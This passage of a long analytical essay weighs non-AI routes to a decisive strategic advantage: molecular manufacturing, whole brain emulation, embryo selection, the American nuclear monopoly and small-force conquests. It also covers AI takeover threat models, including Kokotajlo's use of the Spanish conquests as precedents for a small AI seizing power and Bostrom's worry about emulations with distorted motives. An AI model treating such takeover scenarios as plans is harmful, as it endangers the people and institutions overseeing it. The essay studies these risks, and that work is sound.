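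But reading an order to launch missiles does not stop the missiles. A code-breaker might also forge digital signatures so that an enemy's computers accepted false messages as genuine, but this would do little against weapons disconnected from outside networks. Protecting against code-breaking is also cheap compared with building a missile shield. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST published encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and a state that adopts them everywhere loses only the secrets in messages its rivals have already recorded.

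Like an assembler, an engineered pathogen is powerful because it can multiply from a tiny amount without factories. But it can only make more of itself, and its copies can't occupy a city, run a power station or obey a new order. Gubrud thought a germ weapon would endanger its creators, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. He wrote that "It is easy to kill," but hard to do so with impunity when the enemy is numerous and well armed. In Sotala's terms, a pathogen could give a major strategic advantage but not, by itself, a decisive one.

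### Whether the technology would arrive before strong AI

People could gain a decisive advantage without AI only if they developed the technology before AI could do the research for them, or if AI never became able to. If an AI designs the assemblers, its owners are running what Dewey called an AI-empowered project. Their success might show that a decisive advantage is possible without self-improving AI, but not that it is possible without any AI.

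Advanced AI looks likely to arrive before molecular manufacturing, which counts against the independent route. In 2026 the best published work on mechanical assembly concerns structures of 18 atoms, while AI already leads part of the AI research at Anthropic. If AI takes over almost all the intellectual work of research within two decades, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, it will do so before the 2006 committee's rough date for atomic-scale patterning in industry. Factories that copy themselves would come later still.

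AI also seems well suited to part of the remaining work. Making Smalley's list long enough to build a machine will require searching through many more possible tools and reactions, and much of that search can happen on a computer. Cowie and colleagues, for example, used quantum-mechanical simulations to work out how the carbon pair moves from the tool to the chip. Molecular manufacturing is the sort of long-foreseen technology that pimpale expects AI to invent first.

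Progress on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. Researchers still have to make each molecule and test it at 4 kelvin, and the trial with novice biologists showed that advice from an AI does not always get an experiment finished. This physical work could delay molecular manufacturing for decades after AI had designed it. Such a delay would not strengthen the case for the independent route, because AI would still have arrived first and its owners could be using it for other things.

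Some help from AI should not disqualify a technology as a non-AI route to decisive strategic advantage, since every serious laboratory will soon use AI, just as every laboratory uses computers. It seems better to judge by what explains the lead. If all the competitors have similar AI systems and one pulls ahead because of its instruments, its staff or a lucky discovery, then AI sped up the race but did not determine the winner. If one competitor wins because it has far better AI or far more copies, the advantage comes from AI, even if the weapon is a product of molecular manufacturing.

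Strong AI would also offer a substitute for assemblers. Gubrud thought that military production fully automated by advanced AI would be about as destabilising as molecular manufacturing. Robots and ordinary machine tools could copy a factory without any new chemistry. If doubling took months to a year, as in Freitas and Merkle's estimate for industrial parks, a one-month lead would be worth little, but a lead of several years could still produce a large material advantage.

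That leaves worlds without strong AI. If an effective treaty had stopped dangerous AI projects, Dewey's risk period would be over while the treaty held, and nobody would need assemblers to end it, though a state might still want them for conquest. If AI had stalled for technical reasons, human researchers would have decades to develop molecular manufacturing. Many countries would probably be working on it together and publishing much of what they learned, so the leader might be only months ahead. A lead that short could be decisive if the leader could double its machinery in days, which depends on how much energy it takes to build each kilogram and how much energy the leader can collect before anyone interferes.

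## Whole brain emulation and biologically enhanced researchers

A state with too few researchers to develop something like molecular manufacturing could try to produce more of them, or better ones. Whole brain emulation would do this by copying existing minds into computers, and genetic selection by raising the intelligence of future children. Neither method requires anyone to design an AI. Because these methods aren't weapons, the state would have to gain a decisive advantage through what the new researchers invented, planned or built.

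### Copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes three main steps for emulating a brain. Researchers first scan a particular brain. With present methods, they preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, which destroys the brain. Software then uses the images to trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another) and estimate how each part behaves. Finally, a computer simulates the brain, along with a body and surroundings so that the emulated mind can sense and act.

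Whole brain emulation rests on the hypothesis that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would need only a complete list of its parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

An emulation has to work for the same reasons as the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

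### What the copies could do

Suppose a laboratory scans one excellent engineer and runs 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. In one calendar year, the copies do 10,000 researcher-years of work.

That figure is too high, because the copies would often try the same ideas. If useful output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, 1,000 copies would achieve as much as 32 researchers with no overlap in their work, and the total would fall to about 320 researcher-years. Scanning 1,000 different experts would reduce the overlap, but volunteers might be scarce if scanning destroys the brain.

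Experiments would also take as long as they do now. A project might take people ten years, including one year of waiting for test results. Emulations working ten times as fast would need 1.9 years rather than one, because the wait would still last a full year. Extra copies would not shorten it.

### Hanson and Shulman on who would gain

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher who later worked with Bostrom, debated whether one group could use such copies to take over the world. Their exchange appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts by Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and two guests.

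Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the others to copy the first success quickly, and he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He thought somebody would start selling emulations as soon as one cost less than the wages of some profession, because the revenue would be irresistible even if selling them leaked secrets. The winners would become extremely rich. Their country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson saw no way for it to go further without a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

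Shulman thought that the leader would have good reason not to sell at that point. An emulation that costs less than a skilled worker is also the cheapest available researcher for improving emulations. The leader's progress would then depend on how many computers it had, and no longer on how many experts it could hire. Shulman described the feedback with three quantities, which give the equation

ṡ = h × e(s).

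Here, s is the stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. More knowledge raises e, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who add knowledge faster.

He concluded that a government could set off an explosion of improvement by giving the project a large share of the nation's server farms. The equation supports only part of this. With ten times the hardware, progress follows the same course ten times as fast, so if it was going to peter out, it still will. Growth accelerates by itself only if e rises more than in proportion to s, which is the same kind of condition that Cunningham and colleagues set for AI. Even without that acceleration, the extra hardware would be very valuable to a government with a one-year lead, because it could make ten years of progress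 in that year.

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a leader who uses an emulation for its own research gives up the rent that someone else would have paid, so its researchers are no cheaper than anyone else's. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman answered that investors lend only if they trust the courts to enforce the contract, and that a leader who sold the technology would lose its monopoly, and with it most of the profit.

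Hanson seems right about a company that rents emulations to anyone, since its rivals could hire the same researchers. His argument is much weaker for a government that wants the lead for its own sake and does not care about rental income. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm. Hanson replied that Shulman was predicting a war by assuming that everyone expected one. He thought emulation was no more winner-take-all than most other technologies that lower costs.

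Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether the copies would stay loyal. Shulman imagined a state that scans only carefully chosen, loyal people, tests the copies exhaustively, and restores them from saved versions if their values drift. Millions of workers would then share the same aims. Hanson doubted that they would stay united, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Twins may be a poor guide, because no human organisation has been able to reset its staff. But a reset also erases whatever the copy has learned since it was saved, which would leave it of little use as a researcher.

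The last step in Shulman's scenario is the weakest. His state uses emulations to control military robots and monitor its population, builds up its industry within days, and then extends its control to the rest of the planet. He says a foreign attack on this state would mean nuclear war. So would an attack by this state on other nuclear powers, and he does not explain how it would overcome their deterrents.

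Whoever built the first emulation might not be able to surprise rivals either. Miller expected it to run on rented hardware worth billions of dollars, and perhaps to need ten seconds for a thought that takes a person one. Cheap emulations would come years later. In the meantime, everyone would know they were coming, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on their own projects.

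### How much hardware an emulation needs

Shulman wrote of emulations that think a thousand or even a million times as fast as people. At those speeds, a one-year lead would amount to at least a thousand years of thought. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post whose author worked on it with an AI model, gives far smaller numbers.

It estimates that the state of a human brain's synapses would fill 3 to 5 petabytes, all of which a computer must hold in memory at once. That would take between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. The chips must also synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so communication between them limits the emulation to about five times the speed of a person. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

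On these figures, 1,000 copies would need 20 million chips, half the AI computing power the post expects to exist at the end of 2026. The copies would cost about $350 billion a year and work at half the speed assumed in the example above. A state could hardly assemble that many chips in secret, and would get far more work out of them by running AI.

These are rough estimates for the first emulations, and Hanson expected researchers to cut the hardware needed by several orders of magnitude fairly easily. With a thousandfold reduction, 20,000 chips would run all 1,000 copies. The post says a reduction on that scale may be possible, because one estimate of the computing power needed for the brain's useful work is about a thousandth of what a detailed emulation would take. Its author could not work out how much of that reduction is achievable while keeping the person's long-term behaviour intact.

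### A second transition

An owner of emulations could also set them to work on AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a later summary from the same reading group as Grace's, reports Bostrom's view that if emulation comes first, the world may face a second transition when AI arrives. The group ahead in emulation would have extended its lead by then, and might be able to develop AI with little interference. A moderate lead in emulation could therefore become a much larger one in AI.

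How soon this happened would depend on how fast the emulations ran. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine spending a hundred years on the relevant research in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether Hanson really couldn't build a superhuman AI within a month under those conditions. At five times human speed, the hundred years of study alone would take 20 years.

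Bostrom expected the second transition to be less explosive than a direct jump from humans to AI, because the emulations would already be fast and numerous compared with the new AI. They might also find it easier to control, since the difference in ability would be smaller. But research on emulation could lead to AI modelled loosely on the brain before anyone had a complete emulation, which he thought would probably be bad.

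If a group got ahead through emulation but needed AI to become dominant, its decisive advantage would come from AI, so the case supports a non-AI route less than it first appears to. Strong AI also now looks likely to arrive before human emulation.

### The state of the field in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The largest complete maps so far are of fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), the map contains about 166,700 neurons.

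| Species | Neurons | Largest map at the level of synapses | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system | Simple movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 166,700 | Whole central nervous system | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
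| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | A brain-sized number of simplified neurons, at about 1/120 of real speed |

People have fully checked only 104 of the about 16,000 cells identified in the human sample. The human-scale simulation shows that a supercomputer can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but it does not reproduce any person's brain.

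The worm C. elegans is the best evidence that a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one likely reason. When experimenters stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often did not flow as the wiring suggested, partly because some travel outside the synapses. Most existing maps also lack the molecular detail needed to show how strongly each synapse acts.

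Recordings of living brains could supply some of what the maps lack. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the closest attempt covers about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain. Larger brains are harder to record. Researchers can image dead tissue for as long as they like, but a living mammal's brain is too large and too opaque to record neuron by neuron. They hope to learn from small animals the rules by which structure determines activity, and then apply them to larger brains.

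Learning is the most important gap for anyone who wants emulated researchers. Most models keep synapse strengths fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are poorly understood, and drugs, hormones and lack of sleep affect them. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly and still be, in the author's words, "effectively drunk or insane".

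Some public claims go well beyond this. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon has released the brain model, which follows a 2024 paper, but not the new part, the connection to the body. After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The model playing Beat Saber, a music game, had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of its visual input.

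Mapping is getting much cheaper, though. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a complete mouse brain map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole job would take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose author co-wrote the 2025 report, now gives figures of about $100 million and five years. Part of the saving comes from AI that traces neurons and corrects its own errors, so even this route depends on AI to some extent. The essay predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

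### Selecting embryos for intelligence

Genetic selection needs far less new technology. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can score each one for genetic variants associated with higher intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would produce an average gain of about 4 IQ points with two embryos to choose from, 11.5 with ten, 19 with a hundred and 24 with a thousand.

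These numbers assume that predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos, which would require a nearly perfect predictor. If additive genetic effects (those that simply add up) explain half of the variance in IQ, about half of that, or a quarter of the total, lies between siblings. That quarter corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and a perfect predictor would capture all of that variance.

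Real predictors have done much worse. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, with a wide range of outcomes. In most of the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest. Scores for intelligence are less useful for choosing between siblings because they partly reflect differences between families, such as parents' education. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was promising clients a gain of more than six points, but nobody can test this sales claim directly until the children are older.

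A small rise in average IQ causes a proportionally larger rise in the number of people with exceptional scores. If every child in a generation gained 11.5 points, about nine times as many would score above 145. If every child gained 2.5 points, 1.7 times as many would. But if the parents of only 2 per cent of children used selection, the larger gain would raise the number above 145 by about 17 per cent and the smaller one by less than 2 per cent. A state that wanted thousands of extra geniuses would have to persuade or force a large part of its population to take part, and it could not hide such a programme.

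Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating embryo selection in the laboratory. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Five rounds of choosing the best embryo in ten might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. No one has much idea how a person so far outside the normal range would turn out. The method also depends on being able to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

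Either way, the children would have to grow up before they could do research, so a programme that began in 2027 would produce its first working researchers around 2050. Rivals would have more than twenty years to start their own programmes, develop something else, or offer the most gifted young people better jobs abroad. Theft would threaten the leader less than it threatens the owner of a fixed AI, because a rival who stole a genetic predictor would still have to wait a generation. The leader's head start would therefore be unusually stable, but not obviously decisive, because it would only give the leader a somewhat larger number of very clever people.

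### Self-improvement without designed AI

Yudkowsky placed emulations in the "modified-human family", with the usual human strengths and weaknesses, and did not count them as AI. He regarded a world of unmodified emulations as more of the same, only faster. On that view, a state that used emulations to gain a decisive advantage would have done so without AI. It might still have relied on self-improvement, depending on what the emulations worked on.

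If the emulations designed weapons and left their own software alone, nothing in the process would improve itself. The state's advantage would come from the number of copies and their speed, as with a fixed AI. At 20,000 chips per copy, that advantage does not look large enough to overwhelm a great power.

In Shulman's scenario, the emulations improve emulation technology. This is recursive self-improvement in every respect except that nobody designed the original mind, and Shulman called the result an intelligence explosion. The most powerful version of the emulation route therefore doesn't require designed AI, but it still involves the feedback that makes AI takeoff dangerous.

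Yudkowsky doubted that whole brain emulation could stay free of designed AI for long. He did not see how anyone could make an emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding the mind well enough to write an AI from scratch. He also argued that if engineers could make emulations that efficient without driving them insane, they could make them smarter too. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably copy far more detail than necessary, so engineers could remove a lot by trial and error. Hanson might be right about the early efficiency gains. But the more engineers changed an emulation, the less it would resemble a copied person, and at some point it would be more natural to call it an AI.

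Starting from a human mind may still be safer than starting from scratch. *Superintelligence 27* lists the reasons Bostrom considered, including that people understand human minds better and that an emulation would inherit human values. He was not very reassured, because a copy could be accurate enough to do useful work and still have distorted motives, and many accurately copied humans would be dangerous with that much power.

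Genetic selection has a similar loop, because smarter geneticists could build better predictors and use them to produce even smarter geneticists. Each round takes about 25 years, so three rounds would take until the end of the century.

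## What the American nuclear monopoly and earlier conquests show

No state has ever owned an assembler or a brain emulation, so the best evidence about technological leads without AI comes from history. The clearest case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested its first bomb, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a bomb that could destroy a city, but its government never tried to take over the world.

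### How large the monopoly was

The table gives two counts of the American arsenal. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher one from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an American environmental organisation.

| Year | Bombs (official) | Bombs (NRDC) | Total yield in kilotons (official) |
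|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

The official figures are probably more reliable, since they come from the government that built the weapons. On either count, the United States built most of the bombs near the end of the monopoly. According to the Department of Energy, it built four in 1947 and 123 in 1949. By 1960 the arsenal had almost 5,000 times the explosive yield it had in 1949.

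Delivering the bombs would have been difficult. Battle (2026) reports in *Atomic Cowboys* that in 1947 the Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for dropping them, had only 22 B-29 bombers that could carry one. These planes lacked the range to reach every target and return, so air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept all the bombs itself instead of giving them to the bomber force, and it told very few officers how many there were. A 1947 war plan, Broiler, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. Its planners expected to have at least 100 bombs, but in June 1948 there were barely 50.

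Some crews might not have found their targets. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and much of its information came from interviews with German, Austrian and Japanese veterans who had fought there. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, said in 1948 that he doubted unescorted bombers could get through Soviet air defences to targets whose locations nobody knew accurately. He had a motive to say this, because the navy was competing with the air force for money, but Battle thinks he was close to the truth.

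### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In May 1949 a committee of army, navy and air force officers gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff its estimate of what the planned offensive would do. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) covered attacks on 70 cities over about 30 days. The committee was instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target.

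Even so, they expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by only 30 to 40 per cent, and only temporarily. The attacks might kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people in those cities and injure another four million. They would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would probably make most of its people more determined to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would later slow them. Battle puts those armies at 175 divisions in 1948, with 75 more from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 on the Western side.

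The Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of about 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times the committee's highest estimate. In the comments on Grace's post about decisive advantage, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The second reader has the better case, because the United States had only two to nine bombs in the first year.

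Harmon's committee still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and wanted to use it early if war came. Planners at the Strategic Air Command were more optimistic and believed that air attacks could make Soviet industry collapse. In a collection of declassified documents on the subject, Burr (2007) quotes the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, asking what good it would do to "knock out the Russian industry" if the Soviet army overran Europe.

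Nobody tested these estimates, and the officers who made them had poor information about Soviet industry. But even assuming that every bomb would reach its target, they did not expect the offensive to win the war by itself.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed to end its monopoly by agreement. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* reports that President Harry Truman expected the bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage, but on the day of the Nagasaki bombing he called it "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world". In June 1946 his representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect all countries. No state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.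 Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control began. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to give up its bombs under the Soviet proposal before it could check whether anyone else was building them. At the end of 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

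A temporary lead is a weak bargaining position if the other side expects to catch up. The Soviet Union refused the deal and faced an American monopoly for less than three more years. If it had accepted, it would have given up its best chance of ending its inferiority, while the United States would still have known how to make bombs after destroying the ones it had.

The monopoly did not get the United States its way in other disputes, either. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that if he did not stop stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. The Soviet Union still backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded Berlin that summer, though fear of the bomb may have prevented something worse.

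### Proposals for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced American planning after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal.

The best-known civilian case is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons. A newspaper reported his October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam under the headline *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*. He predicted that if war broke out after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs, Soviet troops would occupy Western Europe and American aircraft would bomb it, leaving it finished except as a site for a few military outposts. Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell* summarises a 1948 speech in which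 he argued that, if Soviet aggression continued, it would be worse to fight after the Soviet Union had the bomb than before, because the West would win faster and with fewer deaths if only one side had atomic weapons.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes an unconditional call for war from a conditional one. He concludes that Russell wanted the West to wage war only if the Soviet Union, under threat of war, refused international control of atomic energy or armaments. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, prefers to call this a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war, and argues that all intentional actions have conditions. Perkins (1996) answers that Russell's proposal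 still carried a lower chance of war than a surprise attack, and that Russell was less blameworthy than commonly thought, though not blameless.

Russell made the dispute harder to settle in 1959 by telling a BBC interviewer that he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," he said, according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz thinks Russell was misdescribing his earlier position.

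Perkins and Blitz seem right about what Russell proposed, but anyone who makes such a threat seriously has to accept some chance of carrying it out. If the chance of a Soviet refusal was one in five, the Harmon committee's highest estimate implies 540,000 expected deaths from the bombing, not counting deaths as Soviet armies moved west. Russell might still have been right that a later war would be worse. He did not know how few bombs there were, and his threat would have worked only if the Soviet leaders overestimated the arsenal or feared even a small one.

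Some of the boldest military proposals came after the monopoly had ended. In April 1950 General George Kenney, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, privately urged Vandenberg to attack as soon as possible. Kenney argued that this would not be preventive war because a state of war already existed. A few months later the air force fired General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of its war college, for saying publicly that he could "break up Russia's five a-bomb nests in a week". Burr notes that air force commanders at a conference that April had been especially worried about their lack of target intelligence on key Soviet nuclear sites.

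### Why the United States did not dominate the world

The United States may have failed to turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance because the advantage was too small, because its leaders did not know the advantage was large enough, or because they knew and were unwilling to use it. Which explanation is right matters for a future technological lead, since a more ruthless government would remove only the unwillingness.

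Truman was certainly unwilling to use the bomb again, and he repeatedly said so in private, according to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the secretary of defence, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the bombs to the armed forces. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later, he told his cabinet that he had refused.

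But that September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but would do so if necessary. A policy paper he tacitly approved the same month reserved the decision for the president and warned against giving the Soviet Union the slightest reason to think the United States might not use the bomb.

But even a president who wanted to conquer the world would probably have failed in 1948. The United States had about 50 bombs, few crews trained to deliver them and no force that could stop the Soviet army from taking much of Europe. The small size of the advantage is therefore enough to explain why the United States had not dominated the world by then. The advantage was less clearly too small in the summer of 1949, but the Harmon committee's estimate suggests it still was.

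The size of the American advantage was connected to the government's willingness to use it, though. In July 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion, and Truman's final budget gave them $14.24 billion. He feared that rearmament would provoke a war. A government bent on conquest would have spent far more on bombers and bombs from 1945, and might have had a much larger advantage by 1949. It is hard to say how much larger, because money could not have bought better designs immediately. The tests that showed how to make more bombs, and more powerful ones, did not take place until the spring of 1948.

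A longer monopoly would have been a stronger test of American restraint. If the Soviet Union had needed eight years instead of four to test a bomb, and American production had grown as it actually did, the United States would have had 1,169 bombs in 1953 and the Soviet Union none. The Soviet test and the Korean War contributed to that growth, so the number might have been lower. The actual monopoly ended just as American factories began to produce a large arsenal. A country with the self-copying factories that Drexler imagined could build one much faster.

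### Knowing that an advantage is decisive

Turchin argues that an actor could have a decisive advantage without realising it, because it does not know what its rivals can do and they may be deliberately vague about it. His example is the Soviet Union's vague claim in 1947 that the nuclear secret was no longer secret. If neither side knows whether it is far enough ahead, both may hold back. To be sure of its advantage, an actor would first need surveillance intrusive enough to reveal what every opponent could do.

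The bluff does not seem to have fooled many people in Washington. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the Soviet test in 1949 ended the monopoly far sooner than American leaders had thought possible. War planners also assumed the United States had at least twice as many bombs as it did. Turchin's general point is sound, but the monopoly is a better example of people overestimating their advantage than of people failing to notice a decisive one.

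He makes an exception for intelligence superiority, because he thinks the side that has it can use it to learn how large its advantage is. The Allies could infer this partly from Germany's continued use of Enigma, and he points out that the messages they read also did not mention any German code-breaking.

The war at sea contradicts much of this. For much of 1942 and the first half of 1943, German naval codebreakers read a cipher that the Allies used to direct their Atlantic convoys, yet the Germans remained confident in Enigma. They could break an enemy's codes without realizing that their own were broken, so their failure to replace Enigma did not show that they had no codebreakers.

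In February 1942, Germany added a fourth rotor to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, which shut the Allies out of that traffic for about ten months. Germany could therefore suspend the Allies' advantage at once without knowing that they had broken its codes.

Turchin's claim is partly right, because reading an enemy's secrets can reveal what the enemy knows. The Allies eventually found proof in decoded German messages that their own convoy cipher was insecure, and they replaced it in June 1943. But this took more than a year, during which U-boats used decoded Allied messages to find and sink ships. An actor planning a surprise attack on a nuclear power would need to find out much sooner if its rival was reading its messages too.

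Even if the Allies had broken every German code, they would have learned only what the Germans sent by radio. A rival can keep its most important secrets on paper or deliver them by hand, and it may not know its own strength well. In April 1948 no American knew whether a B-29 would find its target in the Urals, so a Soviet codebreaker could not have found out by reading American messages.

### Small forces and large empires

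The United States, though a great power, failed to turn its nuclear monopoly into domination. Much smaller forces have succeeded against less prepared opponents. In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese campaigns in the Indian Ocean as precedents for a takeover by a small AI. He said he was not a historian and the cases proved nothing about AI, but he thought they made such a takeover less implausible.

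Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. (Macmillan's textbook page *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon.) The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him until a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 and captured the city.

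Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war over the Inca throne was ending. He invited the victor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and captured him. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts Atahualpa's nearby army at about 40,000 men, or almost 240 for every Spaniard. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom for Atahualpa, executed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local allies. They did not fully control the region until 1572.

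Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing strategic ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, which left merchants a route through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that the plan was complete by 1513. That success was still remarkable for such a small force, but holding a chain of ports gave Albuquerque far less power than ruling the empires behind them would have.

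### Technology, disease and allies

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. Steel armour, horses and guns helped a great deal in Mexico and Peru, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and full training in its use would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had experience, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century.

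Kokotajlo's thought experiment does not isolate strategy as well as he suggests. Five hundred local warriors would also have lacked the Spaniards' resistance to European diseases, their chance of reinforcements from across the sea, and their claim to represent a distant king. He accepts that this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience.

Disease is the most common objection to his account. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and contributed as much to its fall as military resources and strategy did. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir. Pizarro exploited the civil war over the succession.

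When a reader raised the role of disease, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city, that it also killed the Spaniards' local allies, and that Cortés still had to fight a very large army. He thought disease mattered mainly by causing chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's success.

The numbers support him up to a point. If disease had cut a force of 300,000 Aztec warriors by nine-tenths, the remaining 30,000 would still have faced about 1,000 Spaniards. But an epidemic can also kill commanders, leave fields untended and make survivors lose hope, so a society that loses most of its people may lose an even larger share of its strength.

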